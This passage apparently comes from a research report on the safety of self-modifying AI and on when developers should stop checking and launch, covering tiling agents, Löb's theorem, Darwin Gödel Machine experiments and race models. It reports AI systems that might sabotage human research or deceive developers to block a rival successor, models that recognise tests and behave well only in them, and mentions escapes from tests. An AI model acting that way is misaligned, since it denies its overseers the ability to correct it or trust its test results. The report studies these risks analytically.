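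Another reader argued that the risks can't be independent. The AI's way of judging changes either contains a flaw or doesn't, so a run of clean rewrites is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would corrupt one rewrite in a hundred. After 500 clean rewrites, the chance that the flaw exists falls below 0.1%. But if the flaw would corrupt only one rewrite in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%. Developers also have to be able to tell that the rewrites were clean, and a corrupted goal may not show until the AI has an opportunity to act on it.

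A further objection, that later versions could repair earlier mistakes, is right about most bugs but not about one in the part of the AI that decides what counts as a bug. An AI with that fault might leave it alone or change correct code to match it. Becoming more intelligent would not necessarily bring the AI back to its original purpose either, because it could learn what its designers had intended without gaining any reason to act differently.

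The table applies these objections to one example. The first row assumes an independent risk of one in a million per rewrite. The third assumes a 10% chance of a shared flaw that corrupts one rewrite in a million. The fourth assumes that the AI repairs 99% of corruptions before they do harm.

| How the risk behaves | 1,000 rewrites | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and constant | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
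| Falls as 1% divided by n | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Comes from one possible shared flaw | 0.01% | 6% | 10% |
| Constant, with most errors repaired | 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% |

A lack of proof therefore does not always make disaster nearly certain, and Yudkowsky's third premise is too strong if he meant it to cover every realistic case. But a team that would accept a 1% risk from a fixed design could not accept any of the figures in the last column. If errors do accumulate, the U-shaped curve of risk against rigour reaches its minimum at a higher level of rigour.

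### Statistics in place of proof

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI, accepted that the total risk had to stay low but doubted that logic was the only way to keep it there. He suggested using ideas from the theory of martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. Benja Fallenstein, who was studying the proof problem with Yudkowsky's institute, worked out what this would mean.

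Let X measure the AI's quality from 0 to 1, where X falls to 0 if and only if there is a catastrophe, and then stays there. Suppose the AI makes a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least as high as X is now. Then the expected value of X at any later time is at least its starting value. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that X is still above 0. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is therefore at least the starting value of X. If X starts at 0.95, the chance of catastrophe is at most 5%, even over a billion rewrites. Individual changes can be risky as long as each also has a good enough chance of making the AI safer.

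Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since nobody knew what X should measure or how to keep it from falling. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can suggest solutions. For example, an AI might accept a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks.

Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from. Test results hold for situations like those in the test, and he expected each change of context to break the guarantee. He said he would gladly accept a statistical guarantee of sufficiently low risk per change if its assumptions were true. Steinhardt answered that many statistical methods don't require every case to resemble the last, and that a problem without enough structure for statistics wouldn't have enough for proof either. Statistics and proof both need true assumptions about how a change to the AI's code or weights affects its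 goals, and nobody yet has such assumptions for a large neural network.

Steinhardt also had a more practical objection. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs because they can choose ones that are easy to analyse, even though no method works for every program. A self-modifying AI could do the same by considering only changes that it knew how to verify. Fallenstein replied that the AI would have to do more than analyse the next program in detail, because that program would build another, and so on. The millionth version might use design principles that the first could not understand, so the first would need some general reason to trust its successors' reasoning.

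### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called an AI "tiling" if it would approve of building another AI with the same goals and the same way of making decisions. That AI would approve of building another in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

In one commenter's example, an AI bakes cakes inside a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A perfectly written safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The AI then gets permission to rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module could presumably approve a faster sorting routine after checking that it gave the same results, but it is much less clear how the module could approve a cleverer safety module.

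Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The AI can't predict everything the successor will do, or it would gain little by building one. It has to reason more generally that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and whatever the axioms prove is true.

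Löb's theorem blocks the claim that whatever the axioms prove is true. If the axioms include basic arithmetic, the AI can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. "Provable" here means provable from the AI's own axioms. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the AI can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
2. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, the AI constructs a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true".
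3. If L is provable, then the fact that L is provable is itself provable. Combining this fact with L gives a proof of S, so by step 1, S is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if L is provable, S is true. That is exactly what L means, so the AI has proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 now gives S. The AI has proved S.

An AI that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless. To approve its successor without trusting the axioms in general, an AI would have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take was safe. Refusing to change doesn't solve the problem because, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, the AI can't affirm that its reasoning is sound even before the modification.

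An AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms, because strong axioms can prove that weaker ones are reliable. In the simplest version, each generation is weaker than the last, and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents that never fall below a chosen level of reasoning power, each able to justify activating the next. They also extended the method to some environments that the agent only partly knows. Every real AI reasons with probabilities and has limited computing power, but they had only a crude way to extend the method to probabilistic reasoning and no satisfactory way to extend it to limited computing power.

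Yudkowsky admitted that the work was very far from how a realistic AI would operate. He argued that knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is also a long way from building a chess computer, but somebody who can't describe perfect play is confused about the game. One critic replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them would probably be wasted. Developers have since built their most capable systems from neural networks rather than formal logic, and the critic's worry looks well founded for this particular formalism. But the question of how one system can trust another that it can't predict also applies to neural networks.

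Later researchers have looked for ways around Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referring sentences, then presents two systems of logic that avoid the theorem. In *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025), the AI proves that there will be a proof of safety for what its successor does, instead of directly proving that the successor will be safe. People who trust the axioms can then infer safety from the existence of that proof on the AI's behalf.

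*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the fact that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that choose whatever they expect to work out best. One such agent settles on a complete plan for every situation in advance. If its environment rewards only outward behaviour, and not the kind of program the agent runs, then any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good version without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no realistic AI could work out every decision in advance. For an agent that decides one step at a time, Demski and colleagues have to assume that its separate decisions already fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as sketches.

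These results concern whether an AI would keep its present design, not whether that design is good. An AI that tiles perfectly could still have slightly wrong goals, and it would preserve them through every rewrite. Solving the tiling problem would therefore stop a safe design from degrading, but it would also make it more important to get the first version right.

### Machines that test their changes

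The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a self-modifying AI that relies on proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goals. Because it makes no change without such a proof, it is bound to miss some real improvements.

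*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate, meaning a program that always reaches a verdict on whether to accept a proposed change, can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Given any gate, someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Keeping the gate secret or adding randomness doesn't restore the guarantee. The mathematics is old, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't rule out useful gates. A developer can have a safe gate if it is willing to reject many good changes, but then its AI will improve more slowly than a rival's with a looser gate.

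Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof, which they consider impossible to meet in practice. Their system starts from a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses an agent from an archive. That agent studies records of its own test results and rewrites part of its code to produce a new agent for testing. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent did all the rewriting, so that improvements didn't help to produce further ones, the gains soon tapered off.

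The system keeps any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. Keeping such agents is sensible when a bad version can do no damage and the system can return to an earlier one, but it would be reckless after a launch that nobody could undo. The tests can also miss rare faults. The most promising agents faced 200 tasks, and a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks has only an 18% chance of showing up in 200.

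Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out safety, the process could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. The language model and the rules for choosing which agent to modify stayed fixed throughout. Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers another system of this kind, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

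Repeated testing can go wrong even when no AI is trying to cheat. In an example based on a construction by Moser and colleagues, an agent can solve all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. Every update is accepted because it raises the score. After ten updates, the agent scores 10, but it can solve only 10 tasks even with unlimited time. An occasional test with a longer limit would expose the decline. Finding a test that measures what the usual ones miss may be much harder for an AI's goals.

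### A launch at every generation

When a self-modifying AI rewrites itself in a way that nobody could undo, it is launching a new system, and it faces the same decision as the team that launched it. The successor may be unsafe, and the AI can spend longer checking it, but a rival may be moving ahead in the meantime. The team's estimate of residual risk should therefore include the risk from every later launch its AI will make.

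Suppose the first version has a 1% risk of causing catastrophe and will lead to ten successors, each adding an independent 1%. The total risk is about 10.5%. If the team spends another month checking the first version and halves its risk, the total falls only to 10.0%. If the team instead spends that month improving how the AI checks its successors, and this halves the risk from each of the ten, the total falls to 5.8%. Verifying how a self-modifying AI judges changes may therefore be more important than continuing to search for faults in what it does now.

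An AI might refuse to take these risks. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. Suppose an AI that is rewarded for making paper clips builds a better version of itself and copies over that reward. If each is rewarded only for its own paper clips, they are competitors. Even with a shared reward, they may learn different goals from it. If the first came to care about bending metal, because that is how it earned its reward, and its successor learned to prefer casting, the first would consider the improvement a disaster.

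Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that, if AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, which would give people time to solve alignment first. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without pausing, but he thinks people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

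Salib's argument usefully corrects the assumption that any AI able to improve itself will do so. However, people also understand the danger of more capable AI, and they keep building it, partly because they fear one another. Salib expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, since there may be only a few of them and they might be able to show one another their code. He adds that they could also sabotage human research to prevent a dangerous successor. But an AI willing to deceive its developers for this purpose might deceive them for others. His argument also assumes that the AI has settled goals to protect. An AI that only carries out its developer's instructions would not have this reason to refuse to improve itself.

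### How AI companies build successors now

AI already does much of the work on its successors. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers would hardly spend this much on agents that refused to help build better ones, so the reluctance Salib predicted has not yet slowed the work. However, his prediction concerned AIs that could act on goals of their own.

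In this process, as in Yudkowsky's picture, each generation helps to build the next. But he was thinking of one system making perhaps a billion changes to its own code without anyone approving them. A company trains a new model, tests it and decides whether to release it, and repeats this cycle far fewer times. Training also changes an enormous number of weights at once, and nobody can prove what the resulting model will do. If something goes wrong, the company can usually return to the previous model, so most generations so far have not been launches.

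The risk per generation can therefore be much higher than one in 100 billion without making disaster nearly certain, but it still adds up. If each of 20 generations has an independent 1% risk of introducing a fatal flaw that nobody catches, the total risk is about 18%. A company that uses the same tests every time may also select for models that pass those tests, and a clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested.

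Development will come closer to the older picture as AI takes over checking as well as building. Once people approve changes they no longer understand, a flaw in how the AI judges its successors could pass through many generations unnoticed. A developer can limit this danger by keeping earlier models available as independent reviewers and by launching only a system that can't build a successor without human approval. Both measures add time to every generation, so a rival that skips them gains on the developer with each one.

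## When one developer should stop checking

Each extra month of checking usually removes less risk than the month before, while the danger from waiting keeps adding up. A team should stop when another month would add more risk than it removed. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this choice to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. Binder's model includes no rival developer, and the danger from waiting comes from other things that could wipe out humanity, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease.

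### Binder's rule

Suppose the only goal is to reach a future with a safe and very powerful AI, which would then protect humanity from everything else. Let p be the probability that the system would be safe if the team launched it now, so p = 1 − r. For the moment, let h be the chance per year that some other disaster ends humanity first. For a launch at time t to succeed, humanity has to survive until t, and the system then has to be safe. The probability of both is

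P(t) = exp(−ht) p(t).

Waiting a little longer raises p but runs the hazard h for that much longer. The gain outweighs the loss as long as

(dp/dt) / p > h.

The team should wait as long as the proportional gain in p, the probability of safety, exceeds the background hazard. If p is 80% and rising by four percentage points a year, the proportional gain is 5% a year, so the team should wait if the hazard is below 5% a year.

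If checking removes risk at a constant rate k, then p rises at the rate kr. The gain and the loss are equal when kr = h(1 − r), so the team should launch when its residual risk has fallen to

r = h / (k + h).

With k at 10% a year and h at 0.1% a year, the developer should stop checking when the risk falls to about 1%. A developer starting from a risk of 50% would need about 39 years to reach that level. The starting risk affects how long the developer checks but not the risk at which it stops.

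A constant background hazard would eventually kill everyone, so in this model even a very dangerous system is worth launching in the end. The model also sets a limit on the wait. If launching today succeeds with probability p and the background hazard is h per year, launching after T years succeeds with probability at most exp(−hT), so waiting longer than ln(1/p)/h years is always worse than launching today. If p is 50% and h is 0.1% per year, the limit is 693 years.

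Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival would use a higher h than humanity should. With h at 1% a year, it would launch at a risk of about 9%. He concludes that publishing a safety technique could do harm if it brought the risk below the government's limit but not below humanity's. The harm could occur if the government would otherwise have waited until somebody else had a safer system. But if it would have kept checking and launched at 9% anyway, a technique that cut the risk to 5% would help.

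### Adding a rival

From here on, h is the rival hazard again. The disasters in Binder's model always end in failure, but a rival's launch may turn out well. The following extension of his model is this report's own. It assumes that whoever launches first decides the outcome, and that the rival's safety q stays the same. If the team plans to launch at time t, the probability of a safe outcome is

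P(t) = exp(−ht) p(t) + (1 − exp(−ht)) q.

The first term covers the case in which the team gets to launch, and the second the case in which the rival launches before it. A short wait makes the team's own system a little safer. It also brings a small chance of getting the rival's launch, which is safe with probability q, instead of the team's, which is safe with probability p. The team should therefore keep checking while

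dp/dt > h(p − q).

If checking works at a constant rate k, it should launch when

r = h(1 − q) / (k + h).

Since 1 − q is the rival's risk, the team should accept a fixed fraction, h/(k + h), of that risk. If the rival's system is certain to be unsafe, q is zero and the rule is the same as Binder's.

Suppose the team's risk starts at 50%, and k is 0.5 and h is 0.2 per year. Checking then removes about 39% of the risk in the first year, and the rival has about an 18% chance of launching in that year. If the rival's system is 50% likely to be safe, the team should stop after about 2.5 years, when its risk is about 14%. This gives a 72% chance of a safe outcome, compared with 50% for launching at once. The table changes one number at a time.

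| Case | Stop when risk is | Wait | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 0.2, q = 0.5 | 14% | 2.5 years | 72% |
| Rival twice as fast (h = 0.4) | 22% | 1.6 years | 65% |
| Rival certain to be unsafe (q = 0) | 29% | 1.1 years | 57% |
| Checking twice as fast (k = 1) | 8% | 1.8 years | 79% |
| Rival safer (q = 0.75) | 7% | 3.9 years | 83% |

The team should check for more than a year even if the rival's launch would certainly be a catastrophe. Doubling the checking rate raises the chance of a safe outcome to 79%. Halving the rival hazard has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. Making the rival safer helps more in this example, and it also gives the team a reason to check for longer.

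If the rival's system is at least as safe as the team's, p − q is zero or negative. Launching first then gains nothing, so any progress is a reason to keep checking. In the main example, both systems start equally safe, so launching at once is no better than never launching. The team should never accept more risk than the rival's system poses, however fast the rival is.

The rule still works if the hazard changes, provided that it doesn't later fall. Suppose the rival can't launch for the first 18 months, and the hazard is 0.4 after that. The team should still stop at the risk in the second row of the table, which it reaches after 1.6 years. Compared with a hazard of 0.4 from the start, this lead cuts the rival's chance of launching first from 48% to about 5% and raises the chance of a safe outcome from 65% to 76%. If the rival would certainly launch on a known date, the team should use all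 the time before then, as Yvain advised in 2008, and then launch if its system was safer than the rival's.

This assumes that a safe launch stops the rival. If a safe launch has only a 50% chance of stopping the rival, and the rival is otherwise certain to launch, the team in the main example should wait 3.3 years instead of 2.5 and stop checking when the risk is about 10%. The chance of a safe outcome falls to 59%. If launching first can't stop the rival, the team should never launch.

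### Ordinary deaths as the cost of waiting

Bostrom uses nearly the same mathematics in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but the harm from waiting is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, and everyone then died at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If r is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years a successful launch adds. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

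A 97% limit for "now or never" does not mean that a team should launch at 97%, because it could also launch later. When Bostrom allows for this, he assumes that people die at a rate of 2.5% a year before a successful launch and about 0.07% a year after it. The risk at which to launch is then

r = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + k).

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, this is about 19%. Binder's rule gives almost the same answer when h is 2.5%. The gap between Binder's 1% and Bostrom's 19% therefore comes almost entirely from counting ordinary deaths as well as extinction.

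The table shows some of Bostrom's best waiting times.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch can make sense when verification progresses very slowly, because waiting adds little safety, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. A developer should wait longest when progress is moderate.

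Bostrom also calculates the wait for people who give less weight to later years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a team starting at 50% risk with 10% progress should wait 11.3 years instead of 9.4. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. A better future shortens the wait only up to a point, because it also makes a safe launch more important. With the same discount rate and rate of progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%.

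### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom's more detailed models include the burst of safety progress he expects once the system exists. In one scenario, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

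These pauses all end exactly when progress slows. When k drops, the risk that a team should accept jumps, so a system that was too dangerous to launch the day before becomes acceptable without having changed. In the first 1.3 years, the work cuts the risk roughly in half, so a team that started at 50% would launch with about a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the most productive safety work can begin only when the system exists, building it sooner can make sense. In a scenario where the system would normally take five years to build and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if that were possible, then pause for 1.3 years. This depends on safety work progressing rapidly once the system exists. It also depends on the team being able to keep a finished system from launching itself, which is doubtful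 after the escapes from tests in 2026. If an escape is exactly as dangerous as a launch on the same day, the possibility of an escape doesn't change when the team should stop checking, but it makes a safe outcome less likely.

The best plan may be to let test results decide when to launch. In another of Bostrom's models, the team doesn't know its starting risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The team tests the system each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The team launches early if the system keeps passing and works for longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario with the phases described above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

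Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But if the third phase of work removes 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both results as improvements. In the second case, people gain more from the earlier launch than they lose from the extra risk.

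These tests don't distinguish well between moderate risks. A system with a 10% risk passes five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time. The tests are good at catching terrible systems, but only because Bostrom assumes that a more dangerous system fails more often. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass, and the team would launch it early. For a design that might do this, a fixed minimum period of other work is safer than a plan that allows an early launch after a run of passes.

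These calculations leave out rivals, though Bostrom discusses them elsewhere in the paper. He thinks a leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions. This pause would need no new regulator and would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But he finds it unclear who is ahead, and he puts any lead at a few months. The closest he comes to modeling a rival is a case where the world becomes more dangerous once the system exists. If the death rate doubled at that point, the best pause for a system that started at 20% would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

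### Whose lives count

Bostrom openly counts only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom objects that this allows Bostrom to recommend something reckless and then, if challenged, call it a mere calculation. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, and the version he posted online opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors. But he ends with practical advice, so the objection has some merit.

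Haggstrom also argues that people care about more than their own health and lifespan, and that many care about future generations. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom tries to allow for caution by giving less value to each extra year of a very long life. In the example with 10% progress and a 50% starting risk, this discount lengthens the wait only from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Finally, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching.

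One reader found a stranger consequence. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the 97% limit would permit killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. A defender of the paper replied that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so.

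However, Bostrom's 2026 paper sums up his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk to humanity's survival. The earlier paper considered the resources that humanity loses by developing slowly, describing suns that light and heat "empty rooms" when an advanced civilisation could have used their energy to support worthwhile lives. But if the future could last a billion years, with the same value in each, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

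The choice between these standards matters much less when there is a rival. If m is the yearly hazard from everything except the rival, the team should stop when r reaches

(h(1 − q) + m) / (k + h + m).

Suppose m is 0.1% for someone who counts only extinction and 2.5% for someone who counts ordinary deaths, ignoring the short stretch of life before the launch. If k is 0.5 and the starting risk is 50%, as before, the first person would wait about 11 years with no rival and the second about 4.7. With the rival from the main example, they would wait 2.5 and 2.1 years. People who disagree deeply about future generations could therefore agree fairly closely on a launch date, though they would still disagree about how much effort to spend on slowing the rival down.

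### When to pause for safety research

In the models so far, development and checking are separate stages, but a company can also pause development partway to work on safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it should do so. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI and researching safety. Running the current AI is dangerous, as is each step to a stronger one, and safety research reduces all later danger.

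Gan's main figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that a company moving at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It puts the chance of catastrophe in that time at 75%.

A month's pause is worthwhile if it removes more later danger than running the current model for another month adds. In Gan's figures, the total hazard ahead at the start is 1.386, since 1 − exp(−1.386) is 75%. A month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of the hazard still to come, or roughly 0.119. Running the first model for a month adds only about 0.002, so a pause at the start is well worthwhile.

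A pause becomes less worthwhile over time, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. With safety research at its usual level, a pause stops being worthwhile just before the end of month 16. If the company uses its development computing for safety research during the pause, pausing remains worthwhile until late in month 17.

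Gan finds that a year-long pause of this second kind, at the very start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and that no later date does better. This seems to contradict Bostrom, who would pause when the system is finished, but the two make different assumptions about safety research. Gan's main case assumes that work on an early model is just as productive as work on a later one, and that everything researchers learn from the early model still applies to the later one. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by then, the best pause starts after about nine months. Waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

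A company might also have to keep the monthly hazard below a limit. It must then begin its pause before the hazard crosses that limit, however productive later research would be. With the less favourable assumptions about research and a limit of 0.15, only pauses that begin between about months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Earlier pauses don't produce enough knowledge to protect the final models.

A company choosing when to pause must also choose what to give up, because any computing power it moves into safety research has to come from customers or from development (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). In Gan's model, giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7.

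### When nobody knows the rates

A team has to estimate k, h and q before it can use any of these rules. Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety rises with research time, at a diminishing rate. But a team that waits without finding or repairing anything has a k of zero, however long it waits.

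A moderate mistake about the launch date only slightly lowers the chance of a safe outcome. In the main example, that chance is 72% at the best date and at least 69% for any launch between 1.5 and 4 years. A team that believed the rival hazard was 0.4 when it was really 0.2 would launch about 11 months too soon and lower the chance by less than two percentage points. If it wrongly believed the rival was certain to be unsafe, it would lower the chance by between four and five points.

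Mistakes in estimating h and q do much more harm together when both push the launch date in the same direction. A team that believed h was 1 a year and q was zero would launch at once, with a 50% chance of a safe outcome. A team eager to launch is the most likely to make both mistakes, and using the formula would make its decision look careful.

The team learns something about h as time passes. Suppose it thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 a year, an average of 0.25. If two years pass without a launch, the lower value becomes more likely and the average falls to about 0.21. Other evidence, such as signs that the rival has started its final tests, may raise the estimate. The rival may also speed up or slow down in response to what the team does, which a fixed h leaves out.

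The best way to learn k is to start checking. Suppose a team has a 20% risk, the rival hazard is 2% a month and q is 60%. The team doesn't know whether further checking would remove 20% of the remaining risk each month or none at all. If three months of checking removes none, the team's chance of a safe outcome falls from 80% to about 79%. If the checking works, the team can continue and raise that chance to about 91%. The trial is worthwhile even if the team thinks the checking has only a one-in-eight chance of working.

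A team that waits can still launch later, but it can't take back a launch. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues similarly about regulation that restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. But people learn about a technology partly by using it, so they can't learn everything by waiting. The paper considers a 2023 open letter's call to pause large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because building bigger systems has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That supports continuing with systems that people can correct more than it supports launching one they can't.

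Gan shows that a regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is may make promises it can't keep. Suppose it promises that the monthly hazard will stay below about 0.05 and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times too high, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At Gan's assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research. The company has 30 months, so the regulator can't keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

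If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's example, limiting the computing power for development would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would run dangerous models for longer. A year's pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, but only because the company's computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the company would get through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. Gan warns that this benefit could disappear if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress.

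### When the risk stops falling

The simple formula also assumes that k stays constant. The next table uses the three curves from the discussion of testing, which all fall from 20% to 18% in the first month, with a rival hazard of 2% a month and a q of 60%.

| How the risk falls | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 11 months | 6% | 87% |
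| More and more slowly | 7 months | 12% | 84% |
| Towards a floor of 5% | 9 months | 9% | 86% |

A team that assumed steady progress when progress was slowing down would wait about four months too long, which would lower its chance of a safe outcome by less than half a percentage point. If it insisted on reaching the 6% risk at launch it had originally planned for, it would have to wait more than three years, which would be worse than launching on the first day. A wrong assumption about progress therefore does more harm to a team that follows a risk target than to one that follows a rough date, and the team should recalculate the target whenever its progress changes.

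A floor on the risk can also mean that the team should never launch. If its checks can't bring the risk below 10%, and the rival's system has only an 8% chance of being unsafe, more checking of the same kind won't make launching first worthwhile. The team could look for a new kind of check that lowers the floor, or share any safety methods that would help the rival.

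## How competition reduces the care each developer takes

The rules for when to stop checking treat the rival hazard h as fixed, but a developer that hurries can raise h by alarming its rival. In the main example, doubling h cuts the developer's best wait from 2.5 years to 1.6, which gives the rival a reason to shorten its own wait. Finding where this stops requires game theory, which analyzes both developers' choices together.

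### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which is the winner's residual risk at launch.

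Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, a team can make up for the largest possible difference in skill by giving up a tenth of its precautions. If μ is 10 and there are two teams, a team that gives up all its precautions would turn a loss into a win only about one time in ten.

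Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts its safety to 90%, its chance of winning rises to 56%, and its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 51%. The other team's best reply is to cut to 84%. The first team then does best by cutting to 80%, and the teams keep making smaller cuts until both settle at 75%. Each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25%.

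This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues find it by asking what a team gains and loses from a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the gain is εse/μ. The team also loses ε/n, because its AI is now less safe in the share 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

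1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en.

### Why knowledge can make the race more dangerous

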